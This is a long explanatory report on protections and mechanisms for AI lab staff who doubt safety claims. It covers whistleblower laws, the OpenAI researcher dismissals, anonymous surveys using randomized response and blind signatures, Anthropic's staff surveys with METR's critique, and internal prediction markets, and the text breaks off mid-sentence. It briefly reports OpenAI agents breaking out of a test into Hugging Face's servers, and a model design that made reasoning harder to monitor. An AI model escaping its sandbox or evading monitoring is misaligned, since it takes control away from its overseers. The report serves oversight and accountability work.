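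The other three critics have less protection under some laws because they reported nothing. The U.S. Senate bill forbids retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual", so an employer could argue that someone it wrongly blamed did nothing the bill protects. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, closes this gap by also forbidding retaliation against someone the employer believes has reported or may report a violation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive addresses the engineer's problem by expressly protecting people who report anonymously and are later identified.

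### Six laws and proposals

| Law and status | Whom it covers | What the person must reasonably believe | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of the largest models' developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or it has broken SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, her managers, covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Court orders, legal fees |
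| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), introduced May 2025 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The company broke federal law, left advanced AI open to theft, or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, her managers, colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Defence-bill amendment, proposed June 2026 | Employees and contractors | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 |
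| Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft | People building frontier AI | A reasonable-belief standard | People inside the company and outside it | Bars contracts that force disputes into arbitration in advance |
| New York Labor Law section 740, in force | Current and former employees and individual contractors | An employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, normally after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, punitive damages in the worst cases |
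| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI Act reports from 2 August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, former staff | The information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public under strict conditions | Interim relief, full compensation, a presumption that the employer retaliated |

Sayidali and colleagues compared the three federal texts on 20 August 2026, when all three were still proposals. They thought the amendment had the best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year, usually in December. S. 1792 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would have to start over.

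SB 53 is the only law in the table that was written specifically for AI staff and is already in force, but it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. In OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, the company's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have been warning of a real danger, but she might have struggled to show that 50 lives or $1 billion were at stake.

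The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A researcher who runs safety tests clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster and happens to read the results may not, because assessing risk is not her job.

S. 1792 sets no minimum number of casualties and covers any employee or independent contractor. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already included them. They also describe S. 1792 as protecting staff who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but the bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, or that the employee reasonably believes it failed to. An engineer who reports a hazard on the day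 she finds it, before anyone has had time to respond, could face a dispute over whether she is covered.

The bill would give employees up to six years to go to court, but only if they had first complained to the Labor Department. Under the airline procedure, that complaint is due within 90 days, so someone who spent four months deciding could lose the chance to complain or sue.

New York's law is the closest existing match for the engineer's situation. It covers private-sector staff in every industry and does not require a breach of law or a catastrophe. Its main drawback is that she must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. It will also help her little if she works in San Francisco.

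The EU directive gives workers the most help in proving retaliation. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. But the report must concern a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a badly argued safety claim might be evidence of a breach.

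### Where a bare probability falls short

Suppose the engineer tests models in San Francisco and writes to California's attorney general that she puts the chance of a serious incident by March at 30%. SB 53 covers her job and lists the attorney general as a recipient, but her message is still a weak basis for a retaliation claim.

The laws protect people who provide information. If an employee gives the attorney general a number without a reason, she reveals something about her state of mind, but a company would argue that the number contains no information about the company. Her lawyer could answer that the judgement of someone who has read the unpublished tests is informative, which is true in the probabilistic sense. No court has yet decided whether that is enough for protection under SB 53.

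Her message also has to describe the right kind of danger. Courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" mostly under the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. The engineer has given a likelihood and a date but has not said what would happen or to whom, so a reader cannot tell whether "serious incident" means 60 deaths or a week without service.

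An employee who sees a 2% chance of an accident that kills thousands has good reason to speak, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns low-probability disasters like this. But the *Chambers* court also said that harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions should not count. A company would call 2% improbable, and the employee would reply that no one would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. She would do better to describe the conditions under which the accident would happen than to defend the figure.

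She could fix her message by adding two or three sentences saying, for example, that the risk report says the model gives no useful help with biological weapons, that an unpublished test found otherwise, and that her managers refused to repeat it. This identifies a danger and a failure to respond. It may also allege a violation, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Hiding a bad test result might break that rule, but an honest difference between estimates of 1% and 10% would not, because the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

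The repaired message is a disclosure, so it puts her at greater risk under her contract. But when she writes to a regulator, she is usually better off including the facts, because they make a whistleblower law more likely to protect her.

None of the American texts in the table protects her if she gives the figure to a journalist or an outside evaluator, no matter how much detail she adds. An answer in a staff survey might be protected if it describes a danger and reaches a manager who can act on it. A bet probably would not be, because by trading she isn't telling anyone in particular about the company's conduct.

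### Two sets of dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an unrelated complaint made in the same weeks, and outsiders have no evidence to tell which it was.

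A larger dispute began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

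OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak after The Information described, in September, a design in its new Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the vanished messages to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

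OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust". It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, all three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo by an unnamed research leader praised their work, agreed with their recommendations and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

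The researchers gave their side in an open letter and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared its intellectual property. He had been negotiating limits between companies on models that people cannot monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Balesni kept his managers informed, believed he had the support of senior leaders, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

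In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source for The Information and say the article damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, an accusation OpenAI never put to them.

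OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the fired researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's question about the policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR declined to comment to NPR.

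Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have believed that his messages to METR were part of his job while the company believed that he had gone beyond it. The researchers wrote that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time", which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that every rule was clear. But an employee can break a clear rule even when others are unclear, and OpenAI alleges repeated violations. Its silence about the details may protect real secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the allegation.

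In a retaliation claim, it would be easy to show that OpenAI knew about the contacts with outsiders and dismissed the researchers, but hard to show that the law protected those contacts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock knew of no law that covered disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

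Limiting who may receive a report helps protect trade secrets, but OpenAI had invited METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), written by campaigners for whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. It passes over the difference between access that a company grants and material that an employee chooses to send. Still, an employee assigned to help an evaluator needs to know where OpenAI draws that line, and the three researchers asked OpenAI to make this clear. A law could protect good-faith communication with evaluators the company has engaged, without protecting disclosures to every private group.

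The researchers might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability with executives and board members, and all three held jobs that probably make them covered employees under SB 53. If one of them told a manager about a catastrophic risk and that warning contributed to the dismissal, the law would apply, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Their public statements do not identify such a warning. The company's later explanation was broader than the reason Korbak says he heard, which could help the researchers because American courts often treat shifting reasons as evidence of pretext.

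The dismissals can discourage other staff whatever a court decides. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they "could be next, without being told why". Employees who believe her will be slower to contact an evaluator, even when their job requires it, and may avoid encrypted apps because having one could look suspicious.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, but members of the House minority cannot compel a company to reply. Neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the researchers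 appears to have become public. The three researchers still have time to sue, since California generally allows three years for a whistleblower-retaliation claim.

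## Anonymous surveys of staff

An anonymous survey lets an engineer report her doubts without giving her name. A published total such as "40 of 200 staff doubt this rating" reveals little about any one test and doesn't identify her to managers. The survey works only if nobody can trace her answer and the question captures what a decision-maker needs to know.

### How answers lead back to people

Companies call two kinds of survey "anonymous". In a truly anonymous survey, the organiser never learns who gave each answer, while in a confidential one the organiser knows but promises not to tell. A survey that sends each employee a personal link and reminds non-respondents by name is usually confidential. Employees who answer it must trust the organiser to keep that promise, and trust anyone with authority over the organiser not to order it broken.

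Even without names, background questions can identify people. Suppose 200 staff state their team (12 choices), seniority (4), length of service (4) and office (3). There are 576 possible combinations, far more than there are staff, so many respondents will be the only person with theirs. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and a manager who knows the staff needs even less information to identify a respondent.

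Published tables can reveal a person's answer even when no row covers that person alone. If a company reports that 7 of 20 people in a department doubt the claim, and a second table shows that 6 of the 19 non-managers do, then the one manager doubts it too. Organisers often refuse to publish results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten, but readers can still subtract one table from another.

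The minimum also fails to protect staff when their answers are unanimous. If all 12 members of a testing team say they doubt the claim, anyone who sees the total knows how each of them answered. Withholding unanimous results helps only if the organiser also withholds some others, because readers would otherwise learn that a missing result means everyone gave the same answer. It's safer to choose a few broad groups in advance and publish results only for those groups.

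Written comments are the riskiest part of a survey. A comment may mention a test that only three people ran, and its style can identify the writer even if its content doesn't. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues matched anonymous text against the blogs of 100,000 authors and picked the right author more than 20% of the time. An employer with 200 possible writers and years of their internal messages has a much easier task.

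### Randomized response

Stanley Warner proposed a partial solution in 1965. Respondents add randomness to their answers, so that even someone who sees an individual answer can't be sure what the person thinks. Researchers have since developed several variants. In the version that is simplest to analyse, each person answers truthfully with probability p and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability.

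The engineer rolls an ordinary die in private. On 1 to 4 she answers the question "Do you doubt this safety claim?" truthfully, on 5 she says yes, and on 6 she says no, which gives p = 2/3. She should use a real die, because a company's random number software could record the number it generated.

The organiser can't correct any single answer but can correct the total. If π is the true share of doubters, the expected share of yes answers, λ, is

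λ = pπ + (1 − p)/2,

and rearranging gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)/2) / p.

Suppose 60 of 200 staff say yes, so that λ is 30%. With p = 2/3, the estimate is

(0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 20%.

Counting people gives the same result. The die forces about 33 people to say yes and another 33 to say no. That leaves about 27 yes answers among the 133 people who answered truthfully, or 20%.

The added privacy makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / p for n respondents. Here it is √(0.30 × 0.70/200) / 0.667, or 4.9 percentage points. Honest answers to a direct question from the same 200 people would have given a standard error of 2.8 points. With only 16 staff, randomized response has a standard error of about 17 points, so an estimate of 20% would be compatible with anything from no doubters to half the group.

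The choice of p sets how much privacy the organiser buys. If 20% of staff truly doubt the claim:

| Chance of a truthful answer (p) | Chance that a person who said yes is a doubter | Standard error, 200 staff | Standard error, 16 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 3 points | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 83% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 2/3 | 56% | 5 points | 17 points |
| 1/3 | 33% | 10 points | 37 points |

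At p = 2/3, a manager who sees the engineer's yes should raise the probability that she is a doubter from 20% to 56%. She can still plausibly deny having doubts, but a manager inclined to act on suspicion may do so anyway. If she rolls again for each of three monthly surveys and answers yes every time, the probability rises to 97%. She can prevent this by rolling once and giving the same answer each month, as long as her opinion hasn't changed.

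These errors are calculated as if the respondents were a sample from a larger group. If the 200 are everyone who has read the full risk report, and all of them reply, a direct question has no sampling error, but the die still adds about 4 points of error.

Randomized response also solves the problem of unanimity, because in a team of 12 doubters the method will usually force a few to answer no. It is bad at detecting something that only a few staff know. If six people out of 200 know about an omitted test, the true share is 3% and the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the organiser can't distinguish six people from none.

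Studies disagree about whether people follow the instructions. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) checked several methods against the official result of a Mississippi referendum on abortion, and randomized response came closest to the true vote. John and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that some people refused to say yes when the device told them to, because they feared that others would take it as an admission. This made the estimates too low, and sometimes negative. AI researchers should understand the arithmetic better than most people, but those who are afraid of losing their jobs may still not want a yes recorded under their names.

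### Sixteen answers behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's February 2026 survey of 16 staff is the best-documented case of a company using staff opinion to support a safety claim. The survey was not anonymous, because the company could contact people about their individual answers.

Anthropic relied on staff because its automated tests had stopped being useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached or approached the top score on most of them. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 that Anthropic had treated as entry-level researcher performance.

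According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic asked staff in the survey whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Of the five people who did not at first answer "unlikely", three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted all five because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help.

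Earlier surveys focused on the people who used the models most. This time Anthropic also recruited from general research channels and maintenance roles. It explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Both groups would be useful, but a survey of 16 people is too small to compare them.

In the system card, Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the margin to the threshold was unclear. But the summary in the risk report gave only the final count, zero, without mentioning that almost a third of the participants had at first answered otherwise.

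### METR's objections

On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the risk report's section on automated research. METR had seen the survey questions, and it graded each objection by its effect on the argument.

METR considered the answer options a significant problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.5%, but only the second estimate supports a rating of "very low". Even if all 16 respondents had ticked that box without any prompting, the survey would have been consistent with a risk of nearly 50%.

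METR also had significant doubts about calibration, meaning whether people's stated probabilities match how often things happen. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the limits of a model they had barely used.

METR considered the framing, the sample size and the follow-ups minor issues. The survey's title named the safety level the company hoped to rule out, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. It also thought people might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form.

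Following up only on worrying answers biases a survey's result, even if nobody pressures the respondents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of 16 staff think a model meets a threshold, and that each person has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, the first count will include 3.2 real alarms and 2.4 mistaken ones. Perfect follow-up would remove the 2.4 mistaken alarms but miss the 0.8 people who meant to raise an alarm and ticked "unlikely", so the final count would average 3.2 instead of 4. Following up with a random selection of all respondents would avoid this bias.

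METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers. For example, humans might choose the direction of the work while models ran every experiment. A survey about replacing staff would miss that risk, however well the company worded it.

METR accepted the rating anyway, partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without such outside evidence.

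### What Anthropic did next

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report to say that one respondent had never directly answered the main question, and that the question had described the improvements as "modest". METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, details of how long each participant had used the model, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

Anthropic's next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in April, had 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to those respondents, as they had in February, but this time it didn't talk to them. METR had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, so the criticism may have influenced the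 change.

Publishing the uncorrected first answers makes the surveys easier to compare. The number of worried staff rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 in the headline results, but went from 5 of 16 (31%) to 5 of 18 (28%) in the first answers. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so either staff had come to expect more of an entry-level researcher or the groups were too small to show a change.

The survey also mattered less in April. Anthropic had redefined its threshold as a model that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. It now relied mainly on daily experience with the model and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its safety policy. The company admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". METR would find it harder to check one executive's impression of many conversations than to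 identify the flaws in a poor questionnaire.

By August more staff appeared to be worried. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that substantial numbers of engineers were saying a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had also built a new test, CoBench, from problems its staff had already solved. Anthropic's strongest internal model found the root cause of 62.8% of them, below the 85% the company expected of a model able to replace its research staff. Such a test doesn't depend on anyone's candour, though it will stop being informative once models pass it. Anthropic still had very few opinions to go on for some questions, and its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

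In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers. Anthropic can survey far more people. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, it asked 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 how AI had changed their work.

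### Asking about the model or about the claim

Anthropic asked its staff what a model could do, not whether they believed the published rating, and the answers to these two questions can differ. An engineer might think that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a colleague but still doubt that the risk was "very low", perhaps because she worried about partial automation. Conversely, METR accepted the rating but rejected the argument for it.

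A capability survey relies on staff to judge what a model can do, so five people who have spent months with the model may be more useful than 200 who have not. It helps to know who the respondents are, because the organiser can then check their experience, ask what they saw and correct misunderstandings.

A survey about trust in a safety claim asks staff to judge their employer. Anonymity is especially important because the people who wrote the claim may decide respondents' promotions, and even a friendly follow-up message could be intimidating. The survey also needs many respondents because it is meant to measure how widespread doubt is. No AI company appears to have published the results of such a survey.

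The distinction can blur when staff know that their answers will decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because a question about capability is then partly a question about whether to obstruct the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the February evidence flimsy. In remarks quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". Nothing in METR's review shows that such pressure changed an answer. Putting the same question anonymously to a second group would provide a way to find out, which a named survey does not.

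### AIWI's survey of laboratory staff

An outside organisation can ask questions that an employer would rather avoid. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, has opened a survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions.

The core part of the survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI asks what concerns staff are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and can also book an interview. AIWI recommends using a personal device on a private network and stores any contact details separately from the answers.

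AIWI has to keep out impostors without learning who its respondents are. It recruits through routes that give some indication of where people work, and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory responses. These checks would stop a casual prankster, but a former employee could pass them, and so could an outsider whose friends at the company talk about their work.

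The checks also appear to conflict with AIWI's privacy promises. It advertises "no metadata collection", but elsewhere says it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey. Timing data doesn't necessarily identify anyone, but a cautious engineer would want to know what AIWI keeps. Because AIWI doesn't track IP addresses or use cookies, it may also struggle to notice one person answering several times.

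AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results. The report should help explain why staff stay silent. It won't show how many staff doubt a particular safety claim, because AIWI doesn't ask about specific claims. AIWI has also said it will not compare or rank companies.

A company and an outside evaluator could together verify respondents more reliably with blind signatures, a cryptographic method that David Chaum described in the early 1980s:

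1. The engineer's computer creates a random code and disguises it.
2. The company checks that she is on the list of people who read the full risk report, and digitally signs the disguised code. It signs only one per person.
3. Her computer removes the disguise. She now has a valid signature on a code that the company has never seen.
4. She sends the code with her answers to the evaluator, who accepts each signed code once.

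The evaluator knows that an eligible employee answered but not which one. The company can't recognise her code even if the evaluator hands over the files. She should wait a day or two between steps 3 and 4, and use her own device, so that nobody can match the times of the two steps.

### Earlier polls and interviews

People arguing about what AI insiders believe often cite two sources that are now out of date. Neither measured how much staff trusted a safety claim.

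*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites a 2023 poll of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, which estimated a 10% chance that AI able to surpass human oversight would arrive by 2027. The organisers invited people who had published at leading conferences, most of whom had no access to any company's confidential tests. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave 2116 as the date for the same odds. A company that words its questions carelessly could get a similar gap in its own staff's answers.

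The other source is *Defense in Depth* (2024), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies. Some of those staff said privately that their employers put speed ahead of safety and had weak plans for containing a dangerous system. Gladstone interviewed people it had chosen or who were willing to talk, so the report shows that such doubts existed in 2024 but not how common they were.

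Gladstone also asked some of the technical staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that the figures were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but that was the likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right, so a single year can't show whether the respondents were alarmist. Many forecasts by the same people would show this, which is an advantage of scoring forecasts for accuracy in a betting market.

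### Who replies, and how well they judge

People who respond to a survey about safety may be unusually worried, loyal or brave, and a large number of replies doesn't remove this bias. Suppose a company invites 200 staff, 80 reply and 32 of them doubt the claim. The organiser could report that 40% of respondents doubt it, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 120 who didn't reply have doubts, to 76%, if all of them do.

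A higher response rate narrows the range. If 180 of the 200 reply and 36 have doubts, the true share is between 18% and 28%. Companies can raise the response rate by inviting a defined group, giving people paid time to answer, and having an outsider send everyone the same reminder. An open link like AIWI's can't provide these limits because nobody knows how many people saw it, though it can still reveal concerns that no one has thought to ask about.

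Fear is harder to correct for than apathy, because staff who don't trust the survey may give the official answer instead of skipping it, and the response rate won't show that. To check for this, the organiser can ask half the staff directly and have the other half use a private die roll to mask their answers. If the die method produces a much higher estimate of doubt, some of the people asked directly probably hid their views. With 100 people in each half, though, the difference would have to be about 16 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

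Honest respondents can also be wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic's participants in February reported gains from Opus 4.6 ranging from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, but probably not enough to explain the spread.

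These surveys would be more informative if the organiser asked for probabilities instead of agreement with a phrase, defined the event precisely enough that everyone estimates the same thing, and added a few questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the result of a test due next month. The evaluator could then separately report the answers of people who did well on those questions.

If the staff who doubt a safety claim have all read the same report, their doubts may rest on that one piece of evidence, however many of them there are. The survey organiser should therefore ask whether they have any reason for doubt besides the report.

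### A questionnaire for the engineer's company

Suppose 200 employees have read the full report behind the "very low" rating that the engineer doubts. An outside evaluator surveys all of them before publication, using blind signatures to verify that they are eligible. The form has no questions about team, seniority or office and no comment box.

1. How much of the unredacted risk report have you read? *All / the sections relevant to my work / less.*
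2. What is the probability that this model contributes, within 12 months of release, to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage? *Any percentage, or "don't know".*
3. What is the highest probability of such an incident that you would call "very low"? *Any percentage.*
4. Setting aside what you know from elsewhere, does the evidence in the report support the company's rating? *Yes / partly / no / don't know.*
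5. Does the public version describe that evidence accurately? *Yes / partly / no / don't know.*
6. Do you know of important evidence about this risk that the report leaves out? *Yes / no.*
7. Roll a die and tell nobody the result. On 5 answer "yes", and on 6 answer "no". Otherwise answer truthfully: should the company delay release until someone has reviewed this rating again? *Yes / no.*
8. Has anyone responsible for the report suggested how you should answer this survey? *Yes / no.*

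Questions 2 and 3 call for numbers because phrases such as "very low" are vague. If the engineer answers 3% for the risk and 0.1% for "very low", she disagrees with the rating by her own definition, however the phrase was intended. Questions 4 and 5 separate the strength of the argument from the accuracy of the published account, as METR did in its review. Rolling the die protects the answer most likely to anger an employer that has set a launch date.

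Question 6 needs different handling because only two or three people may know about a missing test. The evaluator should not publish the number of "yes" answers to it. A single "yes" is enough reason to ask the company for a list of every relevant test it ran, and that request doesn't identify anyone.

For the other questions, the evaluator publishes how many people it invited, how many replied and the full spread of answers. The only breakdown by group it may publish compares people who read the whole report with everyone else, and only if each group has at least 20 members and their answers vary. If an answer is unclear, the evaluator contacts a random selection of respondents through their codes, whether or not their answers were worrying. Before the survey opens, the company and the evaluator agree what result will trigger a second review. A reasonable choice would be that the answer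 to question 2 exceeds the answer to question 3 in at least 15% of replies, which is 27 replies out of 180.

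## Internal betting on safety outcomes

In an internal prediction market, staff bet on future events, such as a safety failure, and earn rewards for good judgement. They also lose something when they judge badly, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. An engineer who doubts the company's safety claim can bet on a failure and push up its market price without telling anyone why. Executives can then compare that price with the claim.

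### How a company would run a market

Suppose the engineer's company opens a market on its new model. The organiser would take these steps:

1. Write the question. "Will this model cause a serious incident within 90 days of release?" has a deadline, but the organiser must also define "serious incident" so tightly that two strangers would agree on whether one had happened.
2. Create the contracts. A "yes" contract pays 1 unit if the incident happens and nothing if it doesn't. A "no" contract pays the reverse. A price of 0.05 for "yes" implies a 5% chance.
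3. Give every participant the same balance of play money.
4. Open trading. A program called an automated market maker always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, so the engineer need not find a colleague who wants to bet against her.
5. Resolve the question. At the deadline, a person named in advance rules on whether the event happened, and the winning contracts pay out.
6. Turn the final balances into prizes or a published ranking.

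How prizes are awarded affects how people bet. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that Google converted play money into raffle tickets, so a trader who doubled her balance doubled her chance of winning. A single prize for the richest trader would have encouraged reckless bets on unlikely events, because the runner-up would have won nothing.

The company must also decide who sees the trades. Participants need to see only the current price, but whoever runs the software usually has a log showing which account made each trade and when. Play money at least keeps the engineer away from public betting sites, where the authorities may treat a bet based on confidential facts as insider trading.

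### The price formula and one trade

Many automated market makers set prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, derives the prices, which follow from a single cost formula. If traders hold q1 "yes" contracts and q2 "no" contracts, the formula is

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)).

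A trader pays the difference between C after her trade and C before it. The price of "yes" at any moment is

e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)),

which rises as people buy "yes". The organiser chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price.

If b = 100, the organiser can set a starting price of 5% with q1 = 0 and q2 = 294.4, which makes C 299.6. The engineer buys 155.8 "yes" contracts, which raises C to 316.8 and the price to 20%. She pays the increase in C, 17.2 units, or about 0.11 per contract.

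If the engineer believes the chance of an incident is 20%, she expects a payout of 0.20 × 155.8 = 31.2 units and a profit of 14. She has no reason to push the price on to 30%, which would cost another 13.4 units for an expected payout of 10.8. A colleague who believed the chance was 5% would expect only 7.8 units back from the same trade, a loss of 9.4. The trade therefore has a lower expected cost for someone who really holds the doubt, which is what Spence required of a credible signal. With play money, though, someone determined to fake the doubt can easily afford the loss.

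Hanson shows that the organiser's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. If 5% was a sound starting estimate, the organiser should expect to lose at most about 20 units on this market.

The formula works badly for the tiny probabilities that a rating such as "very low" may imply. Raising the price from 0.1% to 1% costs 0.9 units. A colleague who thinks 0.1% was right must stake 230 units to move it back, and gains only 0.9 if no incident happens. Few people would tie up their balance for that, so a price of 1% may mean only that nobody bothered to correct it. Markets are more useful for events with a chance of at least a few per cent.

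### Private forecasts as an alternative

The company could instead ask each reader of the risk report for a private probability and score it later. A scoring rule is proper if people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the engineer believes 20% and reports 20%, her expected penalty is

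0.20 × 0.80² + 0.80 × 0.20² = 0.160.

If she reports 5% to please her manager, it rises to
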